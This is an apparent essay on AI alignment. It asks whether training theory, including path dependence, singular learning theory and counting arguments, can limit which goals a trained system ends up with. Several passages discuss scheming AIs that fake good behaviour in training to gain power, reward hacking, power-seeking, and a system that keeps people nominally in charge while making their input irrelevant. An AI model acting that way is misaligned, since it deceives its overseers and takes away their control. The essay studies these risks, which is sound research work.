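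Among training dynamics, starvation comes closest to excluding a goal in practice, but it depends on conditions that can change. By changing the activation function, Teney and colleagues got a network to use a feature that ReLU networks ignored. New data can also let a network learn a blocked feature. If later training includes mazes where the cheese is not in the corner, the network makes errors again, and w₂ can resume growing.

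The starting weights can also determine which feature blocks the other. If w₂ had started at 0.01 while w₁ still started at one millionth, w₂ would have finished at about 0.98, and the corner would have supplied 98% of the estimate.

### Equal scores, different rules

Path dependence is the sensitivity of the final system to the order of training and to chance events during it. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, measured it in BERT, an early language model. They trained 100 copies of the same pretrained model to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the random starting weights of a small final layer and in the order of the training examples.

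On new examples of the same kind as the training data, all 100 scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. Their accuracy varied much more, from 0% to 66%, on sentence pairs with the subject and object swapped, such as "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor". The second sentence does not follow from the first, but a system that only checks for shared words will answer that it does. On another type of sentence, accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

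The runs gave fairly consistent results in five of the six broad categories of test sentence. On passive sentences that invited the shared-words mistake, every run was wrong at least 96% of the time. Training had narrowed some aspects of the systems' behaviour and let others vary by chance, and which were which could not be told from the ordinary test scores.

McCoy and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which researchers trained 100 copies of each of six types of network on an artificial task. The training data fitted two different rules, as the mouse's mazes did. For some types, every copy followed the same rule. For others, some copies mostly followed one rule and some mostly followed the other. Langosco and colleagues' maze agents resemble the first group because they behaved consistently across seeds, but a different network or task might not produce the same consistency.

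The range of outcomes is harder to establish when some of them are rare. In another of these experiments, most of 5,000 networks failed to combine rules they had learned, but a small number succeeded. A much smaller experiment might have missed them.

Some of the apparent variation between training runs comes from testing on a limited number of examples. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs for each of two sizes of BERT, on a task about whether sentences are paraphrases. The smaller model's error rate had a standard deviation of 0.80 percentage points between runs, but the paper estimates that this would be 0.21 with unlimited test sentences. For the larger model, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08, so most of its variation came from real differences between the trained models.

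These are old, small models, and the experiments repeated only the last stage of training. McCoy and colleagues expected even more variation if the pretraining were repeated too. Larger models do not necessarily depend less on chance or inductive bias. In *Inductive biases stick around* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, argued that once models are large enough to fit all their training data, further improvements from size must come from inductive bias. Rohin Shah replied in the comments that powerful systems would probably have too few weights to fit all their data.

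### Behaviour that an agent never tries

Reinforcement learning also violates the theorems' condition that the set of training examples is fixed. An agent's actions determine what it sees and which rewards it receives, and a reward can strengthen only behaviour that the agent has tried.

In simple training methods, the average push towards a behaviour is roughly the probability of trying it multiplied by the reward. A behaviour worth 10 points that an agent tries once in a million attempts gets an average push of 0.00001 per attempt. A behaviour worth 1 point that it tries half the time gets 0.5, or 50,000 times as much. Training can therefore settle on the second behaviour even though the first would get more reward.

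Exploration can exclude some behaviour almost completely. Suppose a reward requires 20 particular moves in a row, and an untrained agent picks each move at random from four directions. Each attempt has about a one in a trillion chance of success. Even with 200 million attempts, the number of time steps in the original maze training, the agent would have only about a 1 in 5,500 chance of succeeding at least once. For a language model, pretraining determines which behaviours are likely enough to be tried.

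But this filter applies to training behaviour, and a goal also covers situations that never came up in training. Langosco and colleagues' mouse walked past cheese to an empty corner, something it had never done in training. The updates that strengthened its successful routes had also changed what it would do elsewhere. The goal "get the cheese if it lies top right, and otherwise avoid it" passes the filter just as easily, since in training it requires only behaviour that the agent tried constantly.

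Exploration also adds to path dependence, because an agent repeats what it has happened to find. A jar with one red and one blue ball gives a simple model of two equally rewarding behaviours. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random, puts it back and adds another of the same colour. As the jar fills, each new ball changes the share of red balls less, so the share settles. But it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0% and 100%.

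### One run and many

Training can narrow the outcomes of a single run, just as the early draws from one jar rule out most of its final shares. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), a follow-up to the BERT experiment, found evidence of this. The copies that used sentence structure and those that relied on shared words lay in separate basins, which are regions of low loss with higher loss between them. A copy that has settled deep in one basin is unlikely to reach the other by small downhill steps.

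This narrowing helps an investigator only if they can tell which basin a system is in. Otherwise, the list has to cover the outcomes of every run that, as far as they know, could have produced the system. The random seed may fix the outcome, but without a general rule for predicting the result, an investigator who knows the seed still has to complete the run and examine the system, as they would have to without a list.

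Grouping systems by basin might make that examination easier. In the BERT experiment, the basins closely matched the difference in behaviour, so researchers could train many copies of a system, sort them into basins and study a few from each. They would still need to know what to test for. The BERT researchers could interpret the two groups because McCoy and colleagues already had sentences designed to expose the shared-words rule.

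## What singular learning theory says about which solutions are preferred

Singular learning theory, developed by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe, provides a general formula for comparing solutions, which research on the course of training lacks. The theory describes a Bayesian learner, which gives every possible setting of the weights a probability and revises those probabilities as examples arrive. Gradient descent instead adjusts a single setting to reduce the loss. If the formula also held for gradient descent, it might single out a few of the many goals that fit the same training data.

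### When different weights do the same job

Suppose a small network multiplies its input by one weight once and by another weight twice:

output = w₁ × w₂² × input.

The settings (12, 1), (3, 2) and (0.75, 4) all multiply the input by 12, so they give the same function. If the right output is always 0, any setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 is perfect.

Classical statistics mostly deals with regular models, in which different weights give different predictions and any small change to the weights measurably changes the predictions. Models that break either condition, including neural networks, are called singular.

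In a singular model, some solutions tolerate much more imprecision in the weights than others. Near each solution, there is a region of weight settings whose loss is at most ε higher than the solution's. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ, where λ is the local learning coefficient. When λ is low, many nearby settings are almost as good as the solution, so it takes less information to specify one that is good enough. In this sense, a solution with a lower λ is simpler.

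In the small network, let the input be 1 and the correct output 0, so that the squared error is w₁²w₂⁴. Near the solution (0, 1), the error is about w₁², so w₁ must be within 0.01 of zero to keep the error below 0.0001. Near (1, 0), the error is about w₂⁴, and w₂ only has to be within 0.1 of zero. The volume of weights with error below ε shrinks as ε^(1/2) near the first solution and ε^(1/4) near the second, so λ is 1/2 at the first and 1/4 at the second. In a regular model with two weights, both weights have to be precise and λ is 1. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with two-weight models that have these same three values. A regular model with d weights always has λ = d/2, but a singular model's λ can be much lower.

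The solutions (0, 1) and (1, 0) compute the same function but have different λ. The coefficient is therefore a property of the weights, and even complete knowledge of a system's behaviour would not determine it. *Programs as Singularities* (Murfet and Troiani, 2025) extends this point to computer programs. It places the programs of a Turing machine, a simple mathematical model of a computer, in a smooth space by adding "noisy" versions of their codes. The geometry around each program then reflects its internal structure. Two programs that give identical predictions can have different geometries, so a Bayesian learner can favour one of them.

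### The free energy formula

The posterior probability of a region of weights is its probability given the examples. It is proportional to the total, over all settings w in the region, of the prior probability of w times e^(−nL(w)), where n is the number of examples and L(w) is the average loss, measured as the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right answer. The region's free energy, F, is the negative natural logarithm of this total, so a region with lower free energy is more probable.

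Settings whose loss exceeds the region's minimum by much more than 1/n contribute almost nothing, because the exponential makes them negligible. The volume of the remaining settings is roughly (1/n)^λ. The total is therefore about e^(−nL) × n^(−λ), where L is now the loss of the best solution in the region, and

F ≈ nL + λ log n.

The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. A less accurate solution can be preferred if it is simpler, but only for a while, because the first term grows faster.

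Suppose one solution's loss is higher than another's by 0.001 and its λ is lower by 10. It has the lower free energy as long as 0.001 × n is less than 10 × log n, where n is the number of examples. The two free energies are equal at about 117,000 examples, where n/log n is 10,000.

| Examples | Penalty for higher loss | Advantage of lower λ | Preferred solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 92 | Simpler |
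| 117,000 | 117 | 117 | Neither |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 138 | More accurate |

The change is abrupt because the odds between two solutions are e raised to the difference in their free energies. At 110,000 examples the simpler solution is still favoured by about 440 to 1, and at 125,000 the more accurate one is favoured by about 2,000 to 1. Researchers call this switch a Bayesian phase transition.

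### Rival goals with equal loss

"Get the cheese" and "go to the corner" lead to the same behaviour in training, so they have the same loss. The terms in nL therefore cancel, and the two solutions differ only in λ. If λ differs by 0.5, the odds in favour of the simpler solution, which has the lower λ, are n^0.5, or 100 to 1 after 10,000 examples and 1,000 to 1 after a million. With unlimited data, the odds would grow without limit and all the probability would go to the solutions with the lowest λ. The other solutions would then be excluded, as premise 2 of the argument for a closed list requires. This is the best hope that singular learning theory offers for a short list.

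With a finite number of examples, solutions with a higher λ keep some probability. If there were 500 unlisted solutions, each with a λ 0.5 above that of the listed one, then after a million examples each would be 1/1,000 as probable as the listed one, and together they would have a third of the total probability.

The formula also omits smaller terms that matter when the losses are equal. One of them multiplies a solution's probability by a power of log n that depends on the shape of the low-loss region. With a million examples, log n is about 14, so one extra power in a rival solution's favour would cut the odds against it from 1,000:1 to about 72:1. The prior probabilities add another factor, which does not shrink as data accumulate.

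Different solutions may also have the same λ. In the earlier two-weight model of the mouse, the squared error is (2w₁ + w₂ − 1)², so the perfect solutions lie on the line 2w₁ + w₂ = 1. From any point on that line, the error stays at zero if the weights move along the line and rises if they move off it. λ is therefore 1/2 everywhere on the line, including at the cheese-only solution (0.5, 0) and the corner-only solution (0, 1).

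If each weight is replaced with a product of two weights, λ is still 1/2 for every perfect solution. But when gradient descent starts from very small weights in that network, it ends at the solution that relies on the cheese alone. So training can strongly favor one solution over others with the same λ.

The theory is also hard to connect to actual training. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *You Are What You Eat* that the weights gradient descent finds are not necessarily those with the highest posterior probability. The formula also becomes exact only as the number of examples goes to infinity. The critical essay *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* argues that with finite data the errors could be enormous in large networks, perhaps exponential in the number of weights. The exact result also requires exact singularities, and a real network might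 have only approximate ones.

### Measuring λ in trained networks

For most large networks, nobody can calculate λ from theory. The main exceptions are deep linear networks. Researchers usually rely on an estimate that became standard after *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023). They start from trained weights w*, make many small random changes while favouring weights with low loss and staying near w*, and record how far the loss rises on average:

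estimated λ = nβ × (average loss nearby − loss at w*),

where β controls how strongly the sampling favours low loss.

Researchers can calculate λ only for a solution they already have, so they can use it to compare known solutions but not to find ones they have never seen training produce. Given a trained example of every goal on a list, an investigator could rank the goals by λ but would learn nothing about any goals missing from the list.

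Chen and colleagues made some of the first measurements in 2023, in small autoencoders, which are networks that compress their input and then reconstruct it. During training, the loss dropped suddenly from one plateau to another, and the estimated λ rose at these drops. They proposed that the drops correspond to phase transitions in the Bayesian posterior. In 2024, Hoogland and colleagues reported transitions in which λ rose in transformers trained on language and on small regression problems. The small language models first learned to use pairs of adjacent words, then longer sequences, then more complex patterns.

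Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also describe a 2025 experiment by Carroll and colleagues in which transformers could either learn a general method for solving regression problems or memorise the problems in the training set. The transformers first approached the general method, which had the lower estimated λ, and then moved to memorisation. This resembles the trade-off in the free energy formula, with the number of training steps in place of the number of examples.

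Urdshals and colleagues tested the estimates on the much larger Pythia language models, which have 14 million to 6.9 billion weights. They rounded each model's weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5. If λ measures how precisely the weights must be specified, models with a higher λ should need more values. Over selected stretches of training, straight lines fitted the relation between estimated λ and the number of values needed with an R² of at least 0.98.

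The fit may partly reflect a shared trend, because the estimated λ and the required number of values both rose during training. The relation was less clear for other ways of compressing the models. For example, when the researchers replaced weight matrices with products of smaller ones, the largest model's compressibility seemed to level off late in training while its estimated λ kept rising.

The experiment supports λ as a measure of how much information a network's weights hold, but comparing rival goals would require an accurate estimate of the difference in λ between them. An error of 0.5 in that difference would change the predicted odds at a million examples by a factor of 1,000. Urdshals and colleagues warn that their estimates of λ may be systematically biased and that changing β affects them, although in theory it should not. The only value of β with a principled justification made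 the sampling unstable at this scale. A single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on a specialised processor.

### The mouse again

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning. It replaces the loss with the regret, the difference between the best possible average reward and the reward the agent's policy earns. The formula becomes F ≈ nG + λ log n, where G is the regret and n is the number of recorded attempts at the task. For the best policies, the proof requires that no attempt can earn more than the best possible average from its starting position. This condition holds when moves have predictable results and the network can represent an optimal policy, but it fails in many games of chance.

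One experiment tested the theory's predictions on a mouse in an open grid of 11 × 11 squares. Some training levels had the cheese in the top left corner, and others had it on a random square. The mouse typically went through three stages, each with a higher λ than the one before. The table shows the averages over 25 training runs.

| The mouse's policy | Mean estimated λ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
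| Move up or left at random | 28 | 6 |
| Head for the corner, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 47 |
| Take a shortest route to the cheese | 329 | 85 |

At each transition, regret fell sharply and λ rose, as the researchers had predicted. If training had stopped during either of the first two stages, the mouse would have had a goal other than the cheese, even though some of its training levels clearly distinguished that goal from the cheese. Elliott and colleagues suggest that goal misgeneralization may be an example of training favoring a simpler policy over a better one.

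The stages depended on the training settings. The researchers chose the mixture of levels and the discount rate, which sets how much a delay reduces the reward, so that as many runs as possible would show both transitions. With some other settings, the mouse skipped the corner-seeking stage. The estimated λ also drifted down during the last stage, while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

These measurements compare policies with different regrets, so they test the trade-off between accuracy and simplicity, not the choice between equally good policies. λ also depends on the training levels. If the cheese is always in the corner, weights that matter only when it is elsewhere can vary without increasing the regret, so the λ of a cheese-seeking policy may be much lower than 329. Comparing 126 with 329 therefore doesn't show that corner-seeking is the simpler policy on those levels, or that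 a mouse trained only on them will become a corner-seeker.

The theory is also harder to apply quantitatively to rewards than to predictions. The switch between two policies comes when

n/log n = (difference in λ)/(difference in regret).

Doubling every reward doubles the difference in regret but leaves λ unchanged, so the predicted switch comes earlier, even though the best policy is the same. The designer chooses the scale of a reward, whereas a prediction loss based on probabilities has a natural scale. Elliott and colleagues describe the precise relation between their Bayesian formula and gradient descent as an open problem.

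### Simple substitutes for the intended values

If trained systems do favour a low λ, the favoured solutions need not be the ones their developers intended. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues make this argument about systems whose developers try to instil human values through training data. Even if the data specify the intended behaviour perfectly, so that no other solution has as low a loss, following that specification may require many rules, exceptions and fine moral distinctions. A cruder strategy that complies in most cases could have a slightly higher loss but a much lower λ.

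In the earlier example, with a gap of 10 in λ, the less accurate solution was preferred until 117,000 examples. If the gap were 1,000 and the difference in loss were still 0.001, the less accurate solution would be preferred until about 17 million examples. More data would eventually favour the intended solution, but a developer who stopped earlier might get a simplified version of it.

Some simplifications could be dangerous. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues point out that gaining resources helps with a wide range of tasks, so it may be a pattern that large networks readily learn. Elliott and colleagues add that seeking control everywhere may be simpler to represent than a separate strategy for each environment, so a learner might prefer it even if it earned somewhat less reward. In another example, a highly capable system learns from its data that people make comparatively poor decisions.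 It might then keep them formally in charge while making their input irrelevant.

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call the theory's contribution here a proof of concept. The argument depends on assumptions about relative complexity that measurements in small autoencoders or grid worlds cannot settle. For instance, the intended behaviour might have a low λ in a network that already represents human values well after training on large amounts of text. But if the assumptions are right, they make a closed list harder to justify, because there are many ways to follow a long specification imperfectly and most have no name. In Kokotajlo's forecast, these would all fall under the single entry "unintended version of these".

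### Skalse's criticism and the replies

Joar Skalse, who had helped compare gradient descent with random sampling, argues in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023) that the theory does not explain why neural networks generalise well. His main objection is that a low λ need not mean a simple function. His example is a model that fits polynomials using 15 weights. The constant term is one weight, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. He claims that the theory favours complicated polynomials such as x⁴ over simpler ones that fit the data equally well.

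Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who works on the theory, replied that he was not sure which polynomial had the lower λ. If the data determine the polynomial, every polynomial in the example has a λ of 5/2, because each of the five coefficients adds 1/2 whether or not it is zero. But Murfet agreed with the general point that someone could build a model in which the simpler function has the higher λ. In his view, λ measures how hard it is to refine an almost correct solution within a particular model, whereas Kolmogorov complexity does not depend on the model.

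Skalse also objected that the theory leaves out the prior and the map from weights to functions, which together determine a Bayesian learner's inductive bias. Patrick Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, replied in the discussion of Skalse's post that λ is calculated from both of these and the source of the data. He added that Watanabe had proved a result about generalization: when the number of examples n is large, a Bayesian learner's expected error, measured as extra loss per prediction, is about λ/n. With a λ of 100 and 10,000 examples, the error would be about 0.01. Like the older guarantees, this result applies only to new examples from the same source as the training data.

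Murfet separated two questions that people often confuse. He thought the theory came close to explaining how a model with more weights than examples can generalise at all, but was far from explaining why neural networks in particular generalise on real data. Skalse replied that this was exactly his criticism.

There is some reason to expect simpler functions to have lower λ in neural networks. Another participant in the discussion imagined a four-unit network learning from data produced by a three-unit network. The spare unit gives the learner extra ways to change its weights without changing its output, which lowers λ. If a four-unit network had produced the data, the learner would have fewer of these ways. Skalse thought that low λ was almost certainly correlated with simplicity in neural networks, but that this was an additional assumption, not a consequence of the theorems.

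He worried less than some of the theory's supporters about its Bayesian character, because he thought gradient descent was similar to random sampling in practice. Later results from Pakman and colleagues suggest that his confidence was premature for small training sets.

Skalse also considers, and rejects, an idea that comes close to a closed list. The places with the lowest λ tend to be points where several valleys of low loss meet. If these points dominated the posterior, researchers might learn all the ways a network could generalise by examining a finite number of them. Skalse objects that this dominance depends on unlimited data and on an analytic loss, a strong form of smoothness that networks with ReLU activations lack because ReLU has a sharp corner at zero. He gives an example with two weights in which a random walk comes near the most singular point more often than near any other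 single low-loss point, but still spends most of its time elsewhere.

One reply to this objection was that only experiments can settle whether the unlimited-data formula describes real networks well. The formula had worked surprisingly well in a small model with relatively few examples, but it was still unclear whether it would remain useful for large language models.

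## Whether results about functions say anything about goals

Even if researchers knew exactly which functions a training procedure could produce, and how often it would produce each one, they would still need a rule for deciding which goal each function amounts to before they could list the possible goals. Premise 3 depends on such a rule, because it claims that what training leaves, described as goals, is the short list.

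If a goal is what a system's behaviour tends to bring about, two systems that compute the same function have the same goal, because they behave identically in every possible situation. If training could produce only three functions, it could therefore produce at most three goals. But the evidence suggests that training can produce a vast number of functions, so the list of goals can be short only if those functions share a handful of goals. To check this, researchers would have to sort the functions by goal, but existing measures of inductive bias sort them by other properties.

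### Measures that ignore what a goal is about

The AI researcher Quintin Pope described this problem in his *Alignment Papers Roundup*, after reviewing 16 papers on the inductive biases of gradient descent. Several of the papers used the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a small training step on one input, x′, changes a network's output on another, x:

K(x, x′) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(x′),

where ∇f(x) is the set of slopes of the output at x, one for each weight. From the kernel, researchers can calculate a set of basic functions and how fast the network learns each one. As long as the kernel stays roughly constant, a function with a speed of 100 takes a hundredth as many steps to learn as a function with a speed of 1.

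In an untrained network, these functions resemble waves, and the network generally learns low-frequency waves before high-frequency ones. Pope said that ranking the functions by frequency is easy, but ranking them by how much learning them would incline a network towards "liking geese" is much harder. He considered this difficulty the main obstacle to using the kernel to predict behaviour such as deception or power-seeking.

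Other measures have the same limitation. If a network scores each available outcome and picks the highest, reversing the sign of every number in its final layer reverses the sign of every score, so the network picks the outcome it used to rank last. The two networks pursue opposite goals, but they have the same weight norm and their scores vary with the same frequencies. If starting weights are as likely to be positive as negative, random sampling produces both networks equally often. Training data can separate them, but a list of low-frequency or small-norm functions would include each goal alongside its opposite.

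Pope suggested studying the kernels of language models after pretraining instead. In one of the papers he reviewed, a network learned to judge whether points lay inside a disk, and its kernel changed to match that task. Training on text might similarly make meaningful behaviours easier to learn than meaningless ones. Pope had found no paper that estimated such a kernel for a trained language model, and he expected this to be very difficult. As with λ, even a successful estimate would only let researchers compare behaviours they had already described.

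### A short goal in a large system

Simplicity might seem to provide a better translation between functions and goals, because both can have short descriptions. *Scheming AIs* (2023), Joe Carlsmith's report on whether AI systems will fake good behaviour during training to gain power, found that people use "simplicity" in several ways without saying which they mean.

"Re-writing simplicity" depends on how long a program must be to reproduce the network's algorithm in a language such as Python. "Parameter simplicity" depends on how many weights the network uses to run that algorithm. Carlsmith's "trivial simplicity" is just another name for high probability. If any of a thousand townspeople could be a murderer, "the murderer is a man" is more probable than "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog". If we call the first hypothesis simpler for that reason, we can't then use its simplicity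 to explain why it is more probable.

The two substantive kinds of simplicity apply to a whole algorithm, of which the goal is only a part. Carlsmith discusses a 2022 analysis by Hubinger that adds up three parts:

complexity of the system = complexity of its world model + complexity of its optimisation procedure + complexity of its goal.

The world model is what the system has learned about how the world works. Hubinger's analysis assumes that the candidate systems differ only in how complex their goals are, which would make the system with the simplest goal the simplest overall.

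Carlsmith doubts that a simpler goal makes for a simpler system overall. A schemer, which performs well in training for the sake of some other goal, has to work out why reward is useful to it and when to stop cooperating. A system that simply pursues the intended goal doesn't need this reasoning. Suppose the intended goal takes 60 bits to describe and the schemer's goal takes 10, but the schemer's extra reasoning takes another 200. The schemer then takes 150 more bits to describe in total, even though its goal is simpler.

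Mallen and Shlegeris note that people discussing whether training favours simple motivations usually mean the simplicity of the goal in isolation. The theorems and experiments on simplicity bias are about the whole system. For example, the λ of 329 that Elliott and colleagues estimated for their cheese-seeking mouse reflects everything the network does to find a route, and nobody knows how much of it comes from the cheese being the target.

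"Win" is a very short description of a chess program's goal, but a network that wins at chess needs many weights. Carlsmith avoids this difficulty by counting only the weights needed to aim at a goal, not those needed to achieve it. This distinction is reasonable if a system has a separate part that sets its aim. It is much harder to draw if we identify a goal by what the system's behaviour tends to bring about.

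### Whether a system has a goal to find

Nora Belrose and Pope deny that AI systems will have such a separate part. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), they criticise what they call goal realism, the view that a system's goal is more fundamental than its behaviour and explains it. In the simplest version of this view, the system has a "goal slot", and changing its contents would redirect all the system's abilities towards a new goal. Belrose and Pope argue that training is unlikely to produce such a system because it would be inefficient. It would have to keep information that might help with any possible goal, and could not take shortcuts that work only for its current one.

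They defend goal reductionism instead. On this view, a system learns many rules of thumb that different situations activate, and people talk about goals to categorise the resulting behaviour. Carlsmith replied that explicit goals seem to explain some human behaviour. For example, someone may buy a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there and have worked out that the flight would get them there.

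Belrose and Pope argue that even an explicit objective inside a system may be a poor guide to what the system does. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates N plans with a language model, uses a classifier to estimate each plan's risk of leading to a malpractice lawsuit, and picks the plan with the lowest estimate. Its behaviour depends on both the classifier and the plans the language model tends to propose. If N were enormous, the system would probably find plans that exploit the classifier's errors, such as telling staff to clean the operating room constantly and never operate. Belrose and Pope do not expect the system to blackmail the administration into cancelling surgery, because the classifier was trained on ordinary medical plans and nothing in that training would lead it to give the blackmail plan an extreme score.

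An investigator who found this objective in the system's code might wrongly conclude that the system's goal was to prevent lawsuits by any available means. The correct entry in a list of possible goals would have to describe the combined effect of both components, which is much harder to name in advance.

Reductionism about goals still allows the easier half of the translation from functions to goals. Belrose and Pope accept that a system's goal cannot change without its behaviour changing in some possible scenario, so there can't be more goals than functions. But their view undermines the assumption that exactly one entry on the list is true. If goals are descriptions of behaviour, several entries may each describe a system moderately well, or none may. Ruling out the worse descriptions would then leave the best entry on the list, but that entry might still describe the system poorly.

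They also discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's argument that natural selection could not determine whether a frog aims at flies or at small black dots, since the dots around it are usually flies. They reply, following the philosopher Alex Rosenberg, that no frog has a goal that precise, and that evolution only had to produce frogs that behave well in the situations they are likely to meet.

This merges "flies" and "black dots" into one entry only as long as both predict the same behaviour. If somebody drops black pellets in front of the frog, the difference matters again. An AI system may meet such a case after its release, just as the mouse met one when researchers moved the cheese. Belrose and Pope think that the behaviour in a system's training data makes its goals fairly easy to predict. But they say it is a major open question which patterns in those data will have more influence in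 unfamiliar situations, and a closed list would have to answer that question.

### Functions, programs or weights

Belrose and Pope's essay mainly criticizes the counting argument that training will probably produce a schemer because far more goals can motivate scheming than can motivate good behaviour. They compare it with an obviously bad argument about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. More than 10⁴³⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ functions fit those examples, and almost all of them get most other sums wrong. Judging by this count, the network should fail on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalize.

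Hubinger replied in the discussion of the essay that one should count algorithms, such as the programs that could compute each function, rather than the functions themselves. A straight line is a single function, but a huge number of programs compute it, because one can pad the shortest one with instructions that do nothing. A function that needs a long program leaves less room for padding. Counting programs of a given length therefore favours simple functions and predicts that the network will generalize.

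One of the essay's two authors answered that gradient descent adjusts the weights of a network whose structure, size and running time are fixed, rather than searching through programs of different lengths. The author also denied that there is an objective fact about which algorithm a network implements. Hubinger maintained that his criticism did not depend on any particular model of programs, and said he would happily count settings of the weights if researchers understood them well enough.

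This dispute affects how much probability to give goals that are not on the list. The same set of goals could have a tiny share of the functions and a large share of the weight settings. Hubinger also acknowledged that under realistic assumptions about neural networks, it is hard to connect low-level properties to high-level ones such as deception. Pope, on the other side of the dispute, had identified the same obstacle in his review.

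*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) uses Bertrand's paradox to show why the choice of what to count matters. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that fits exactly inside it.

| How to choose the chord | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Pick two random points on the circle and join them | 1/3 |
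| Pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at right angles to it | 1/2 |
| Pick a random point inside the circle as the chord's midpoint | 1/4 |

All three methods spread probability evenly, but each spreads it over a different quantity. The essay compares talk of a "space of goals" to a map projection that makes Greenland look almost as large as Africa, because such talk reduces complicated systems to a few features and may badly distort their proportions.

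Bertrand's paradox disappears once someone specifies how to draw the chord. Training specifies how to draw a function, since engineers choose the distribution of starting weights, the data and the procedure. If researchers also had a rule that assigned a goal to each function, they could in principle calculate the probability of every goal by adding up the probabilities of the functions assigned to it. Better knowledge of training would improve the estimates of those probabilities, but it would not provide the rule.

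### Different goals in different contexts

A system may also pursue different goals in different situations. Mallen and Shlegeris mention research at Anthropic on a model that cheated to get reward when writing code but behaved as intended in conversation. If a list has four goals and a system works in five contexts, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 ways to assign a goal to each context, and only four of them use the same goal throughout.

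An investigator could narrow the 1,024 combinations to one with only 15 eliminations, by ruling out three goals in each of the five contexts. But the investigator has to know what the contexts are and be able to test the system in each one. Suppose the fifth context is "when no human can intervene", and researchers cannot create it convincingly. Perfect tests in the other four contexts would still leave four combinations, which would differ in the system's goal in the situation where that goal matters most.

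The contexts may be hard to find. For example, the goal "get the cheese if it is in the top right, and otherwise avoid it" divides mazes into two contexts, but nobody would notice the boundary between them from training.

Mallen and Shlegeris give a reason to expect fewer piecemeal combinations. When a system meets a new training task, a narrow motive from an old task may not help, but a more general motive can guide it towards high reward straight away, so training strengthens the general one. They compare this to language models, which learn general patterns because these help predict many texts, while memorising one text helps only with that text.

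The strength of the pressure towards general motives depends on how varied the training is. Mallen and Shlegeris think it highly plausible that developers will use only a handful of ways to calculate reward, so a system could do as well as possible with one narrow motive for each. The pressure therefore makes many combinations less likely, but premise 2 requires that they be ruled out.

Their definition of a motivation can't exclude any goals either. They define it as something that favours actions the system expects to lead to a particular result, and the result can be as small as a closing bracket after an opening one. They point out that this definition can describe any behaviour, because for each context we can say that the system seeks to perform the action it performs there.

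Mallen and Shlegeris consider this flexibility useful because it lets them describe goal-directed and other behaviour in the same terms. But it also makes the statement "this system has some combination of motivations" true of every possible system. With contexts this narrow, the only way to translate functions into goals is to call each function a goal, so the list of goals becomes as long as the list of functions.

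### How finely a list divides goals

The opposite extreme is a list with two entries, "the intended goal" and "some other goal". It is exhaustive by definition, so its completeness does not depend on any facts about training by gradient descent.

The second entry, "some other goal", makes no definite prediction, because one unintended goal might lead a system to fail a given test while another leads it to pass. To rule out the whole entry, an investigator would need evidence against every unintended goal. Anyone with that evidence would already have shown that the goal is the intended one, so elimination would add nothing. The entry is a catch-all that contains almost everything the investigator wanted to distinguish.

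An intermediate list can be exhaustive by definition and still have some testable entries. In Mallen and Shlegeris's model, fitness-seekers pursue something that causes selection, such as reward, and schemers pursue something that selection makes possible, such as long-term power. Adding "both" and "neither" makes the list cover everything a system could seek.

Researchers can test some differences between these entries, for instance by credibly offering a high reward for openly harmful behaviour. A system that seeks reward would take the offer, while one that seeks lasting influence would refuse, because accepting would give developers a reason to retrain it.

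But some possible motives do belong under "neither". Mallen and Shlegeris give the example of a system whose developers reward it whenever they judge that it has advanced their company's AI research. It might come to value that progress for its own sake, although the progress neither causes the reward nor results from selection. Progress and reward are linked only because the developers designed the reward that way. A system with different motives in different contexts could also belong under several entries at once.

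Dividing these entries further would make their predictions more specific. "Seeks long-term power in order to make paperclips" predicts more than "seeks something that selection makes possible". However, logic no longer guarantees that a finer division covers all the possibilities. Showing that it does would require facts about what training produces, and so would rely again on the disputed premises about inductive bias.

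### Goals built from features the network already has

The most promising reply is that networks may build goals from features they already have. By the time a language model begins reinforcement learning, it has features that correspond to things like honesty, reward and people's approval. Connecting one of these features to the model's choices might be much easier than creating a new one through training. If researchers could identify all of a network's features, they could state a limit on its possible goals in terms of goals rather than frequencies or norms.

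Carlsmith's discussion of simplicity supports the first step. Suppose a model has a trillion weights and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept takes at most a million weights on average, or a millionth of the total. A capable model has to represent honesty anyway to understand people, so making honesty a goal requires only the additional weights that connect the concept to the model's choices. Carlsmith thinks the number of additional weights may be extremely small.

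If a model forms a goal by pointing to a concept it already has, pointing to nearly any concept takes few extra weights, which makes a short list of possible goals less likely. Carlsmith imagines a model with 2⁵⁰ concepts (about 10¹⁵), any of which could become a goal. An efficient labeling system needs at most 50 bits on average to pick one out. If each bit takes one weight, choosing an average concept instead of the one with the shortest label takes at most about 50 extra weights, or one twenty-billionth of a model with a trillion weights.

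Whether 50 bits is a small difference depends on why training favours simplicity. The explanation Carlsmith finds most convincing is that simpler algorithms leave more weights free for other work, in which case 50 weights out of a trillion would hardly matter. But if a goal's probability halves with every extra bit, as in the idealised picture of random networks, 50 bits reduce it by a factor of about 10¹⁵. Even then, there could be enough concepts with long labels to make up for the low probability of each.

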